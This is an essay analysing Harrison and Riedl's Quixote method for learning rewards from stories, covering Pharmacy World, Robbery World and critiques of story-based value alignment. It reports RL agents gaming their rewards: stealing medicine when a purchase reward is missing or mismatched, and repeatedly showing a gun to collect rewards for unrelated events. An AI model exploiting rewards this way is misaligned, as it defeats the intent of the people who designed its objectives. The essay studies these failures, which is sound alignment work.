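Under the second rule, the agent gets a smaller reward for a doubtful match than for a close one, so it has some incentive to choose the action that fits the event better. But the differences are small: with a threshold of 0.6, every reward is between 1.2 and 2 points, and a detour with two unrewarded steps is never worth it for a single event. This probably matters less in the robbery simulation, where a character can enter or leave the bank in one action. In the pharmacy simulation, the agent has to walk between buildings,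 which may be why the researchers needed a larger base value there.

### Learning between the events

Q-learning then works as usual, except that the agent keeps a separate set of estimates for each node in the tree. The share of random actions starts at 80% and falls gradually, over 200,000 attempts in the pharmacy simulations and 500,000 in the robbery simulation. Each update moves an estimate halfway toward its new value. The discount factor is 0.9 in the robbery simulation and 1 in the pharmacy simulations. With a factor of 1, later rewards count in full, so only the 1-point penalties encourage the agent to hurry.

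The agent learns the steps that the stories leave out. A story may go directly from the bank to the pharmacy, but the agent still has to find its way there. The tree divides the errand into smaller tasks, and in each one the agent has to get from the current event to one that can follow it. Where the tree branches, the agent can choose the continuation that brings the most reward in its environment, counting later rewards.

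Harrison and Riedl saw an advantage in letting the agent depart from the stories when it can reach its goal more efficiently that way. A robot in an unexpected situation may well need this freedom. But it also lets the agent steal if the rewards for buying are too small to make up for the extra steps. The stories influence the agent only through the rewards, so it has no rule that it must follow even when breaking it would earn more reward.

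A later method from Riedl's group does without the tree. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) noted in *Story Shaping* that the earlier technique needed dozens of stories, and designed theirs to work with one. Their program extracts simple facts from the story, such as that the character drinks coffee, and rewards an agent in a text-based game when one of these facts becomes true. Only facts that are new in the current game count, so the agent can't earn the same reward repeatedly. By design, the program ignores the order of events, and the agent has to discover any necessary order by trial and error. The agent would learn to get medicine before taking it, because the game enforces that order, but it wouldn't learn to wait in line before paying unless the game enforced that too.

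### How Quixote differs from learning by demonstration

Unlike a demonstration, a story doesn't have to be a complete run through the agent's own environment. One of Peng and colleagues' example stories includes a cup of coffee, although the game has no coffee.

Quixote also makes a different assumption from inverse reinforcement learning about what the examples mean. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behavior is optimal. Later versions of the method can handle incomplete or partly mistaken examples, but they still infer the reward that best explains what people did.

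Quixote treats the stories as the boundaries of acceptable behavior. Its reward only has to keep the agent's best policy within those boundaries, and the agent may never act out most of the stories. In the pharmacy example, John goes to the bank in story 3 but not in story 1. If both stories began in exactly the same circumstances, they could both be optimal only if the total reward were the same with or without the trip to the bank. Quixote doesn't need the rewards to be equal, because either story is acceptable and the agent can follow whichever earns more.

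Because Quixote's designers decided in advance what form the reward takes, it avoids a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where many different rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything makes any behavior optimal. But Quixote also learns less about what people value. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from people's choices how much they care about, say, saving time compared with being polite. In Quixote, that balance depends on how often writers mention an event or how closely its wording matches an action, and on a base value that the researchers picked because it worked.

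## Pharmacy World: teaching an agent to buy medicine instead of stealing it

Harrison and Riedl first tested Quixote's rewards in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town they built in which an agent can either buy medicine or steal it. When every event in the stories had its proper reward, the agent learned to buy the medicine. In later tests, they removed single rewards or let imperfect language software attach a reward to a second action, and the agent sometimes learned to steal.

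### The simulated town

Pharmacy World is a gridworld, a map of squares that the agent crosses one step at a time. It contains a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, and the agent has to return to the house with medicine. The pharmacy has a strong medicine, which is preferable but requires money and a prescription, and a weak one, which requires only money.

To get a prescription, the agent needs a medical examination at the clinic or the doctor's office, and an examination fails 25% of the time. If the agent tries each place once and the results are independent, both examinations fail about 6% of the time, leaving it without a prescription. Harrison and Riedl included the weak medicine for these cases, because otherwise the agent could finish the errand only by stealing.

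The agent can get both money and medicine honestly or by theft. Getting either one honestly takes two actions, since the agent has to ask the bank teller or the pharmacist before it can withdraw money or buy medicine, while stealing takes one. An agent that goes straight to the pharmacy and steals the medicine also skips the trips to the bank and the doctor. The published descriptions mention no alarm, guard or police, so theft seems to have no consequences in this town.

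The simulation covers only part of the example Georgia Tech used to publicize the work. In the press release, Quixote rewards a robot for waiting patiently in line and paying. The plot graph for Pharmacy World has an event for each kind of purchase but none for waiting in line, so the experiments could show whether the agent pays but not whether it waits its turn.

### Stories written by the researchers

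The plot graph has 13 events. The character leaves the house, visits the bank and one or both of the medical buildings, gets or fails to get a prescription, withdraws money, goes to the pharmacy, buys the strong or the weak medicine, and goes home. The graph produced 213 stories, which form a tree with 827 nodes.

Harrison and Riedl drew the graph and matched its events to the agent's actions by hand, so no crowd workers contributed stories. They explain in their paper with Banerjee that earlier work had tested the cleaning of crowdsourced stories, and that writing their own let them control the test of the new parts.

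This is a reasonable way to find out whether the rewards work, but it makes the task easier. The researchers knew the town when they wrote the stories, so they could include every event that the agent needed a reward for. Ordinary storytellers might leave out the withdrawal or even the payment.

None of the 13 events is a theft. The stories contain no thief who gets caught and no customer who decides against stealing, so they give the agent no information about theft.

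### What the agent learned

The agent trained with the rewards and settings described earlier, including the loss of 1 point for any action that didn't advance it in the tree. It learned a different course of action for each outcome of the examinations:

| Examinations | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The first succeeds | Gets a prescription at the clinic, withdraws money, buys the strong medicine, goes home |
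| The first fails, the second succeeds | Fails at the clinic, withdraws money, gets a prescription at the doctor's office, buys the strong medicine, goes home |
| Both fail | Fails at the clinic, withdraws money, fails at the doctor's office, buys the weak medicine, goes home |

At the bank and the pharmacy, the agent asks for what it wants before taking it. Harrison and Riedl compared the learned policy with the stories used to create the reward and found all three courses of action acceptable by that standard. This confirms that the reward had the intended effect, but not that the behavior would seem normal to anyone else, which they examined in a user study.

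### The user study

Participants watched replays of two agents in a graphical version of the town and chose the one that acted more like a human, or answered that both were equally humanlike. One was always the Quixote agent, and the other was either a baseline agent or what the researchers called the human agent.

The baseline agent learned by trial and error from a simple reward for returning home with either medicine. The human agent followed a script. To write it, the researchers asked three people unfamiliar with the project to play through the errand under each of the three conditions, and copied what the majority did.

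The study ran online for several weeks. Each participant could make three comparisons, one for each outcome of the examinations, but some stopped early. The 83 participants made 199 comparisons, an average of about 2.4 each.

| Compared with | Examinations | Quixote agent more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | First succeeds | 23 | 2 | 7 |
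| Baseline agent | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline agent | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human agent | First succeeds | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human agent | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human agent | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

For each row, the researchers used a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from an even split among the three answers, and all six results were significant at the 5% level. Participants found the Quixote agent more humanlike than the baseline agent under every condition, choosing it in 74 of 108 comparisons. They mostly rated it as humanlike as the human agent when the first examination succeeded, and less humanlike when an examination failed.

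The result for the human agent when the first examination failed is barely significant, with a chi-square value of 6.08 against a threshold of 5.99. But if we leave out the people who saw no difference, 13 of the remaining 16 chose the human agent. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

Some answers must have been guesses. When the first examination succeeded, the Quixote agent and the human agent behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 participants chose one of them as more humanlike. Guessing can't explain the much larger differences between the Quixote agent and the baseline agent.

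The paper doesn't describe the baseline agent's replays, so it is less clear what participants disliked about them. The agent probably stole the medicine, since theft is the shortest route to the reward and the easiest to discover by trial and error. But the reward as described doesn't penalize extra steps, and with a discount factor of 1, wandering around town before going home earns as much as going directly. Participants may have reacted to the theft, to strange movements or to both.

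Participants also judged only which agent seemed more like a person, and people sometimes steal. They did not judge which agent behaved better or which they would trust with their own prescription. Their answers about the human agent show that judgments of humanlikeness and good behavior can differ. Both agents got their medicine honestly, but participants often found one more humanlike, apparently because it did things in a different order.

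### Finishing one errand before the next

When the human agent failed to get a prescription, it kept trying before it did anything else. After failing at the clinic, the Quixote agent went to the bank and then to the doctor's office, because this was more efficient. Harrison and Riedl suggested that people prefer to finish one task before starting another, and that participants noticed when the Quixote agent didn't.

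Harrison and Riedl took this idea from interactive fiction. Nelson and Mateas's *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (2005) describes a program that steers players of a horror game toward a satisfying plot. The program scores possible plots on seven features, including "thought flow." A plot scores higher on this feature if a player who finds a safe then looks for its combination, and lower if the player gets distracted in between. Thought flow reflects a game designer's view of what makes a good story, so it gives Harrison and Riedl a name for their explanation but little evidence for it.

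A decision-making experiment in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (the vmPFC is a region at the front of the brain) offers some indirect support. Participants collected one of several goods and received a reward only when they had filled a net. They stuck with their current goal more than an optimal strategy would. Giving up a goal for a better one and stopping at the bank between two medical appointments both involve leaving something unfinished, though they aren't the same.

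Quixote's reward couldn't have taught the agent this habit. The reward for an event depends on how many stories contain it, regardless of where it comes. If 200 of the 213 stories had put both medical visits before the bank, the agent would still have earned the same points for going to the bank in between, as long as at least one story allowed that order. Harrison and Riedl proposed adding a general preference for finishing tasks but left this to future work.

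### Removing single events

Harrison and Riedl simulated story events that the program can't match to any action. They removed single events from the tree, retrained the agent with the same settings, and checked whether it still behaved acceptably.

It was, except when they removed Withdraw Money, Buy Strong Drugs or Buy Weak Drugs. In each of these three cases, the agent stole.

Many of the other events matter less because the town's design requires the agent to carry them out. For example, if going to the bank earns no reward, the agent still has to go there to get money. Once inside, though, it can steal the money instead of withdrawing it. Without a reward for the withdrawal, the agent loses 2 points by asking for the money and withdrawing it, but only 1 by taking it. The agent then presumably used the stolen money to pay for the medicine, because buying medicine still earned a reward.

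The same calculation applies at the pharmacy. If buying the strong medicine earns nothing, the agent loses 2 points by asking and paying, and 1 by stealing. It can therefore have a prescription and enough money and still take the medicine without paying. A higher base reward wouldn't prevent this, because the removed event would still be worth nothing and the agent would earn the other rewards, such as the one for going home, whether or not it had paid.

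Money and the two medicines seem to be the only things the agent could steal, and every time the researchers removed the reward for getting one of them honestly, the agent turned to theft. Most removals did no harm, but that is weak evidence that the method is robust, because it mostly reflects how few other ways to misbehave the town offered.

Harrison and Riedl drew a similar conclusion about the cause. If an agent can complete a task in several ways and loses the reward for the acceptable one, it goes back to finishing as fast as possible. They thought it important to correctly match the events that earn this reward. But to know which events need this care, someone has to think of the unacceptable alternatives in advance, which is much of the work the stories were supposed to save.

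### When "buy" also matches "pick up"

The other test used the automatic matching described earlier. The software made some mistakes, but most were harmless. For example, it matched Go To Pharmacy to both going inside the pharmacy and going outside it. Since the agent can't do both at once, this didn't change what it learned. When an event matched several actions, all of them acceptable, the agent's behavior remained acceptable.

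But the software also matched the event Buy Strong Drugs to two actions, purchasing the strong drugs and picking them up. Both action labels contain the words "strong drugs," so both look similar to the event, even though picking up the drugs without asking first is theft.

A made-up example shows why the agent would steal. Suppose it is standing in the pharmacy with money and a prescription, the base reward is 10, and later rewards count in full. Buying and stealing both match the rewarded event, but to buy, the agent must first ask the pharmacist, which earns no reward and loses it 1 point. Buying therefore earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while stealing earns 10. Both actions take the agent to the same place in the tree, so it can earn the same rewards afterward, and stealing stays 1 point ahead.

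Harrison and Riedl suggested weighting each reward by how confident the software is in the match, which they did in the October version. In this example, buying would then earn 10 times its match confidence, minus 1, and stealing would earn 10 times its own:

| Confidence for purchasing | Confidence for picking up | Buying earns | Stealing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 7 | 7.5 |
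| 0.80 | 0.70 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 7.5 | 7 |

The agent buys the medicine only if the confidence for purchasing is more than 0.1 higher than for stealing. In the second row, the software correctly scores purchasing as the better match, but the agent still steals. In general, the difference in confidence has to be greater than the number of extra steps divided by the base reward. If the pharmacist also asked to see the prescription, and this took another unrewarded step, the difference would have to be greater than 0.2.

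A smaller base reward makes the problem worse. With the value of 2 that Harrison and Riedl later used in the robbery simulation, the two matches would have to differ by more than 0.5 to offset one extra step. But if both matches have to be above a threshold of 0.6, they can differ by at most 0.4, so in this example the agent would always steal.

Raising the base reward helps as long as the software scores the honest action even slightly higher. With a base of 100, a difference of just over 0.01 is enough. But the software measures how similar the words are, and the honest action may not have the closer label. If someone had labeled the purchase "pay the pharmacist" and the theft "get strong drugs," the theft might well have been the closer match to Buy Strong Drugs. A higher base reward would then make stealing even more attractive.

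Designers of reward functions can do this kind of arithmetic before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends adding up the rewards for two courses of action, one clearly better than the other, and checking that the better one has the higher total. It compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The calculation was possible for nine published reward functions, and seven of them gave the higher total to the car that crashes.

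The same paper warns that rewards designers adjust by trial and error until the agent behaves well may work only in the setting where they were tested. Harrison and Riedl likewise said their base reward of 10 was probably specific to Pharmacy World.

### A higher payment for buying

The agent in these experiments bought the medicine because buying brought a higher reward, and it stole when that reward was removed or when stealing brought it too. In the press release, Riedl had predicted that an AI that adopts a society's values "will strive to avoid unacceptable behavior." The Pharmacy World agent acquired no aversion to theft, and avoided it only because stealing usually brought a lower reward.

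This would be true even if every reward were correct. Suppose again that the agent is in the pharmacy with money and a prescription. If it asks for the medicine, buys it and goes home, it loses 1 point and then earns at most 10 for each of the next two events, for a total of 19. If it steals, it stops advancing in the tree, so it loses 1 point for the theft and 1 for going home (leaving out the walk, which loses the same number of points either way). The difference is 21 points. If there were a line at the counter, and no event in the stories rewarded waiting, a wait of more than 21 steps would make theft the better choice. A larger base reward would only raise that threshold.

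Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticize a similar practice in training neural networks. Developers often handle a strict requirement, such as a safety level, by adding a penalty with a fixed weight to the quantity the network is trained to minimize. The weight determines how much performance the network gives up to get closer to the requirement, but it doesn't specify the requirement itself. Finding a suitable weight can also take many training runs. In one of their examples, a network had to set at least half of its parameters to zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a weight that achieved this without removing too many.

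Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating non-negotiable requirements as constraints. One method automatically increases the penalty for as long as the network violates the constraint. For Pharmacy World, the constraint could be zero thefts. This would express the norm much better than a reward for buying does, but a program can count thefts only if someone has specified which actions are thefts, and Quixote's stories don't include that information.

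Harrison and Riedl returned to the problem with other colleagues a few years later in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier et al., 2021). They point out that demonstrations don't necessarily show how important it is to avoid an action. They used a language model that had learned from *Goofus & Gallant* to tell acceptable from unacceptable behavior. Because the comic includes examples of bad behavior, the model could recognize bad actions that no one had listed.

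In Superhero World, one of their test environments, the quickest way to finish the task is also harmful, as in Pharmacy World. The agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. It can also do the informant a favor and persuade the robber to surrender, which takes longer. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned to prefer the violent route. For two other agents, the researchers multiplied the task reward by the model's score for each action, and both almost always took the peaceful route. For one of these two, a reward could become a loss if the model scored the action as more bad than good.

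These agents' behavior still depended on how the reward from the model compared with the task reward. In Clerk World, a simulated post office, the agent earns points for stamping forms and misses some whenever it stops to help someone. The same two versions hardly ever helped there, probably because the reward from the model didn't make up for the lost points. Al Nahian and colleagues also tried policy shaping there, which leaves the task reward unchanged and uses the model's output to re-rank the actions at every step. This agent helped much more often, but its task score was only about 40% of the highest the researchers observed.

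The wording of the actions still affected what the agent learned. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and the researchers trained one version of the Superhero World agent separately on each set. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the acceptable actions. With the third, the model misjudged some of the descriptions, and the agent learned a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable behavior.

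## Robbery World: training characters from 60 crowdsourced stories

The Pharmacy World agent learned from stories that its designers had written. For their next experiment, Harrison and Riedl used the 60 bank-robbery stories that Mechanical Turk workers had written for Scheherazade. They built a simulated bank called Robbery World and trained its characters to act out the kind of robbery the workers had described. Every policy trained on the stories passed the researchers' test, including one they expected most people to find unnatural.

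### The simulated bank

Robbery World has three characters: John the robber, Sally the bank teller, and the police, who act as a single character. The only two places are inside the bank and outside it. John starts outside and Sally starts inside, while the police are in neither place until they arrive outside. The objects are a cash register, a bag, a note, a gun, a revolver and some money. The register and the bag can hold the money, and the characters can carry everything except the register.

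Characters can move between the two places, give objects to each other or take them, pull out a weapon, show it to someone, or shoot. They can also open the register and put money into it or into the bag. Only Sally can press the alarm or call the police, and only the police can arrest someone. There are 97 actions in all, and only one can happen at a time. The scenario ends when John leaves the bank with the money, when the police arrest him, or when he dies.

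A single policy chooses the actions of all three characters. The reward is the same whoever acts, so training does not favor keeping John away from the police. The policy learns something closer to a script for the whole scene than to a robber's strategy. Harrison and Riedl hoped a person could eventually play one of the characters while the policy controlled the others. They thought the policy would contain enough information to respond to anything the player did, but they left this to future work. One difficulty is that the policy's estimates assume it will also choose John's next action, and a player may choose differently.

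Training took 500,000 attempts, two and a half times as many as in Pharmacy World, which was enough for the estimates to settle in every experiment. As before, an action that advances the plot earns up to 2 points, depending on the match, and any other action loses 1 point.

### From 60 stories to 350,000 plots

The researchers first cleaned the stories with Scheherazade's method, which generated about 350,000 sequences of events, nearly 6,000 for every original story. They called these sequences plots, to distinguish them from the stories people had written. Most were small variations with the same events in a different order.

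So hardly any of these plots is a story that someone told. Quixote treats them all as acceptable, although people who edited Scheherazade's robbery stories for Li moved nearly five events per story on average.

Quixote then removes every event that matches no action in the simulated world. One of the 60 stories ends with a court convicting John, but Robbery World has no court. In Li's plot graph, Sally can scream or cry, but Robbery World has no action for either, so a correct matching leaves out these signs of her fear.

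Removing events also reduces the number of plots, because plots that differed only in the position of a removed event become identical. For example, three events that can happen in any order form six plots, and removing one event leaves only two.

### Two policies without stories

For comparison, Harrison and Riedl trained two policies with simple rewards and no stories. They called a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponded to one of the plots used for training. Neither policy was consistent.

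One policy earned a reward when the scenario ended, no matter how. It learned to have the police arrive immediately and arrest John before he had taken any money. This ends the scenario quickly because John starts outside the bank, where the police arrive. Later rewards count for less, so the policy gains nothing by letting the robbery go ahead. It failed the test because it skipped to the end of the trajectory tree without completing any of the earlier events.

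The other policy earned a reward when John left the bank with the money. John walked in, opened the register, took the money and walked out, while Sally did nothing. This failed because John interacts with Sally or the police in every story in the corpus.

Both outcomes are mild for a bank robbery. In one, no robbery takes place, although the police arrest a man who hasn't yet done anything. In the other, John threatens nobody. The test counts them as failures because people don't describe bank robberies that way.

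### Matching by hand and by software

The researchers then trained four policies with rewards from the stories. For one, they chose by hand which actions corresponded to each plot event, to find out how well Quixote could do if the matching were perfect. The resulting policy was consistent. In its version of the robbery, Sally takes the money from the register and the police arrive.

For the other three, software matched events to actions by comparing their wording, with similarity thresholds of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A higher threshold accepts fewer matches, so more events disappear from the plots:

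| Similarity threshold | Different plots left | Nodes in the trajectory tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 |

Even the lowest threshold left less than 1% of the original 350,000 plots. Harrison and Riedl saw this as some evidence, though not proof, that the method can handle large sets of stories, because the simulated world limits how many different plots remain. They are partly right, since a tree with 6,047 nodes is only about seven times the size of the one in Pharmacy World. But some of the reduction comes from the software's mistakes, because at a threshold of 0.8 it removed events that the characters could have acted out.

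The police are the clearest example. At 0.8, the software found no match between the police's actions and the events in which they appear, so the learned robbery doesn't involve them. The three remaining plots are also very short. Their tree has 11 nodes, so none can have more than 11 events, while the average story Scheherazade generated from its robbery graph had 23.

At 0.7, the policy behaved much as it did with the hand-made matches. The software still missed two events, Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving, but the characters performed both actions anyway, presumably because later events depended on them. For example, Sally has to take the money from the register before she can hand it over.

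The rewards make this barely worthwhile. Suppose the next event in the tree is Sally giving John the money, and the match has a similarity of 0.7. Taking the money from the register loses 1 point, and giving it to John then earns 1.4 points, or 1.26 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.26. If two unrewarded actions were needed, their penalties would exceed the reward, and further rewards later in the plot would have to make up the difference.

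In Pharmacy World, by contrast, the agent could steal instead of making a purchase that earned no reward. Reinforcement learning can fill a gap in the stories only when the missing step is necessary.

### When showing a gun counts as seeing someone

With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the software accepted matches that made no sense. It matched the event "John sees Sally" to an action, although no action in Robbery World corresponds to that event. Showing Sally the gun earned a reward for many different events.

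The ban on pronouns may have contributed to this, because it filled the corpus with the names "John" and "Sally." If the action labels also contained them, the repeated names would have raised the similarity between events and actions that had little else in common.

The trajectory tree is supposed to stop an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it doesn't when the software has matched several events to the same action. Suppose John should see Sally, approach her and then show her the gun, but the software has matched all three events to showing the gun. John can then complete all three by showing it three times. Each time, the policy moves to a new node and earns a new reward, because the tree records the events the software detects rather than what John actually did.

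Adjusting each reward to the quality of the match, as the researchers suggested after Pharmacy World, doesn't solve the problem either, because "John sees Sally" has no good match to favor over a poor one. A similarity of 0.6 still earns 1.2 points, while every action that doesn't advance the plot loses a point, so showing the gun is the better choice.

Harrison and Riedl lowered the threshold to simulate software getting worse at matching. But a high threshold causes errors too, such as the missing police at 0.8. The 0.7 threshold worked best of the three, but the researchers could tell only by looking at what the characters did. Someone training a character for a new situation would have to do the same, even though the system was meant to make training easier for people who can't program.

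### What the consistency test measures

All four policies trained on the stories were consistent, including the one at 0.6. The test checks the path through the tree, so it accepts the software's matches whether or not they make sense. For example, it would count showing a gun as seeing Sally if the software did.

The test is also easy for any policy that Quixote trains. Such a policy earns points only by moving down the tree, and every complete path is one of the training plots, so it will pass as long as the rewards are high enough to lead it to the end of a path. The results support the researchers' conclusion that Quixote biases learning toward the plots in its training corpus, but they are much weaker evidence that the characters behave as the workers described.

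The standard also changed with the threshold, because the researchers compared each policy with the plots used to train it. Once the software had removed the police from the plots at 0.8, the policy couldn't fail for leaving them out. The researchers used a stricter test for the two policies without stories, which assumed perfect matches. Judging all six policies by the hand-made matches would have been fairer. By that standard, the policy at 0.6 would almost certainly have failed, since showing a gun would no longer have counted as seeing Sally.

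Unlike Pharmacy World, Robbery World had no user study. The researchers said most people would find the behavior at 0.6 unnatural, which is very plausible but is their own judgment. Nobody outside the project judged the other three policies, so it is unclear how natural they would have seemed.

### The usual way to rob a bank

In both Pharmacy World and Robbery World, Quixote replaced the most efficient behavior with the behavior people expect in that situation, whether or not they approve of it. The fastest way to get the medicine in Pharmacy World was to steal it, but the agent learned from the stories to pay. In Robbery World, the characters could have gotten the money fastest by taking it from the register without speaking to anyone, but they learned from the stories to act out a confrontation.

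Robbery World was a reasonable choice for the paper's stated purpose of helping people without programming skills create video game characters. Games need enemies, so a robber who robs a bank convincingly is a good result. The same method becomes a problem when it is supposed to teach an agent to behave well.

DARPA described Scheherazade as able to handle any topic for which people generally agree on the main events. People can agree on the main events of a crime as easily as on those of an errand. A rough measure of how much the workers disagreed is the share of their sentences in Li's corpora that belonged to no shared event. It was 17% for visiting a pharmacy, 23% for robbing a bank and 42% for making coffee.

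In a remark about the Pharmacy World agent, quoted in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories. By the same reasoning, the policies in Robbery World learned to prefer a robbery.

Georgia Tech described the method as rewarding an agent for acting like the protagonist, but such a reward doesn't prevent this. Guzdial and colleagues found that a central protagonist tends to emerge from any plot graph. In the robbery graph it is John, who performs all the actions that move the story forward, while Sally mostly reacts to him.

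In the 2016 Science Friday radio interview *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, Riedl said that the bad guys in stories usually get what they deserve, so a machine should in theory be able to learn that certain behaviors lead to bad outcomes. Quixote's reward cannot represent this lesson. When the police arrest John, the plot advances, so the arrest earns up to 2 points, just as handing him the money does. The policy learns that an arrest is a suitable ending to a robbery, not that it is a reason to avoid robbing the bank.

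The interviewer also pointed out that a machine that learned from television would see a lot of shooting. Riedl replied that antiheroes are a small minority in everything a society produces, and that machine learning picks up the most common patterns. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, he argued against selecting stories at all, because more examples make it easier to find "average behavior." But Quixote learned one situation at a time. Robberies might be rare compared with ordinary bank visits in a large library, but all 60 workers wrote about a robbery because the instructions asked for one. The average behavior in their stories was therefore to rob the bank, and more stories of the same kind would have reinforced that pattern.

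## The claim that stories teach values, and the objections to it

Riedl and Harrison proposed that a machine able to understand stories could learn the values of the culture that told them. That claim is much broader than a simulated pharmacy or bank could test. Riedl had whole libraries in mind, not 60 accounts of the same crime, so the behavior of the characters in Robbery World doesn't refute the claim by itself.

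### From value alignment to machine enculturation

In the abstract of their workshop paper, Georgia Tech researchers Riedl and Harrison defined value alignment as a property of an agent that can pursue only goals that benefit people. They had in mind artificial general intelligence, a system that could handle as wide a range of tasks as a person, and alignment was meant to keep it from harming anyone on purpose or by accident. Programmers would struggle to list every harmful act, so Riedl and Harrison concluded that the system should learn values instead. They hypothesized that it could learn them from stories, where a culture expresses its values without stating them. Their experiments concerned only the last step, turning stories into a reward that prevents "psychotic-appearing behavior," such as robbing a pharmacy to save time.

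A machine could also learn values from laws, surveys or conversations, so the argument needs a reason to prefer stories. One reason is that stories contain social protocols, examples of proper and improper behavior, and ways of coping with adversity, as Riedl and Harrison note in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people follow it but find it hard to explain. Stories are also plentiful. Cultures already produce "a wealth of data about themselves" in books, television and movies, as the two wrote in a passage quoted by R&D World. According to Discover, Riedl also sees stories as "proxy experiences" that teach children how to behave and could do the same for a robot, which has no childhood to learn from.

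Riedl calls this project machine enculturation, which means instilling a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers. He wanted computers to relate to people more easily and to avoid harming them, physically or psychologically, or disrupting their social lives. He saw the protagonists of fiction as acting out their culture's values in everything from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. But authors rarely state those values, so he expected that a computer would have to understand narrative as well as a person does to extract them. Quixote falls far short of that understanding, and Riedl presented it only as a proof of concept.

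An agent can know a culture's values without acting on them, just as a con artist knows how honest people behave but still cheats. Riedl wrote that agents acting in accordance with social values will naturally avoid harming people whenever possible, but this assumes that they already act on those values. In Quixote, the motivation has to come from the reward, and the pharmacy agent stole when the reward for an honest purchase was missing.

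It is also unclear what counts as a value. In another paper for the same workshop, Sotala argued that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and proposed one based on how the brain attaches feelings to mental representations. Quixote works without a definition because it needs only examples of behavior, but without one, nobody can tell from its reward whether it has learned a value or just a habit.

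### Seven assumptions

The argument and the two systems together rest on seven assumptions. Riedl and Harrison stated some of them, and the others are implicit in how the systems work.

1. A culture's stories hold its values. Riedl and Harrison stated this in the workshop paper, and Riedl repeated it in his position paper, *Computational Narrative Intelligence*.
2. What is typical across many stories is acceptable, so nobody needs to select them. Riedl said this in interviews. The systems depend on the first half, since they keep the events that many writers mention.
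3. The learner should act as the protagonist does. Riedl stated this too, and Georgia Tech described Quixote in these terms.
4. Values have to become an explicit reward. Riedl and Harrison presented this as their method and did not argue that it was the only one. Their choice of reinforcement learning made it necessary.
5. Events in stories correspond to actions the learner can take. Only the systems imply this. Riedl acknowledged that stories contain events a machine can't carry out.
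6. Stories show thoughts and reasons as well as acts. Riedl named access to characters' thoughts as an advantage of stories over demonstrations, but the systems make almost no use of it.
7. Each situation needs its own set of stories. The systems imply this, but the researchers wanted the opposite. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they hoped to give machines general values instead of rules for specific situations, but Quixote worked best on jobs very similar to its stories.

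### When typical behavior is wrong

The robbery stories show that people can agree on how something usually happens without approving of it. The same problem arises in lawful situations. Suppose 60 people describe a ride on a crowded bus, and in most of their stories nobody offers a seat to a passenger on crutches. An agent trained on these stories would learn not to offer its seat.

Riedl answered by aiming for something more modest than moral goodness. In an interview with Ariel Conn, *Ethics And Creativity In Artificial Intelligence*, he said that teaching robots ethics means helping them avoid conflict with the wider society and culture. Vice reported that he was aiming, at most, for an AI with values as good as our own. This suits etiquette, since waiting in line is right largely because everyone else does it. But it is a poor answer when most people treat someone badly, because a robot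 that joined in would not be in conflict with the majority.

It also matters whose behavior is typical. Riedl told Conn that robots should not be one-size-fits-all culturally, and that they could learn from the stories of different continents or of subcultures, such as inner-city and rural communities. But someone would have to keep these stories apart, because combining them favors the largest group. Suppose that in 100 stories about meeting a stranger, 80 characters shake hands and 20 bow. Under Quixote's first reward rule, a handshake would earn 8 points and a bow 2, so the agent would shake hands everywhere. To learn to bow in Japan, it would need a separate set of Japanese stories. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar narrowing in language models. When models interpreted the morals of stories in different languages, their answers were close to the typical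 human answer but varied much less between languages than people's did.

A culture's library also contains values that it has since given up. Vice made this point about the Bible, which Riedl wanted to include. A program that counts patterns across the whole library weights each period by how many of its stories survive, which may have little to do with how many people still share its values.

### Antiheroes, villains and the choice of stories

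Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist, told Vice that the approach seemed sensible because fiction gives access to other people's inner lives. But he called the choice of stories a political question and saw "no way not to filter it." In his view, the developers of such a system make judgments at every point.

Riedl objected that anyone who curates the stories claims to know better than all of society what is right. He also argued that leaving out stories about antiheroes would give a false picture of that society. He therefore wanted to include everything available, from fables to science fiction.

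Antiheroes may be as rare as he thought, but many stories have a villain who lies, steals or kills, so a program that counts what characters do would find a lot of crime. To discount it, the program has to know which characters to imitate, and it can't learn that by counting. Imitating the protagonist would exclude most villains but still include antiheroes. Vice gives the example of Robin Hood, who is both a criminal and the good guy.

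Riedl's position therefore needs both rules, so that the learner does what most protagonists do. The combined rule is more plausible than either rule alone, but his systems couldn't apply it because they never identified the protagonist. It would still give some wrong answers because, as the Monitor pointed out, human heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking the rules.

A contributor to the forum discussion *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* suggested giving a machine stories in the order children hear them, starting with fairy tales in which good and evil are clear and moving on to more ambiguous ones. The order would make no difference to Quixote, which combines all its stories into one tree before training begins. Someone would also have to judge which stories are simple and which are ambiguous.

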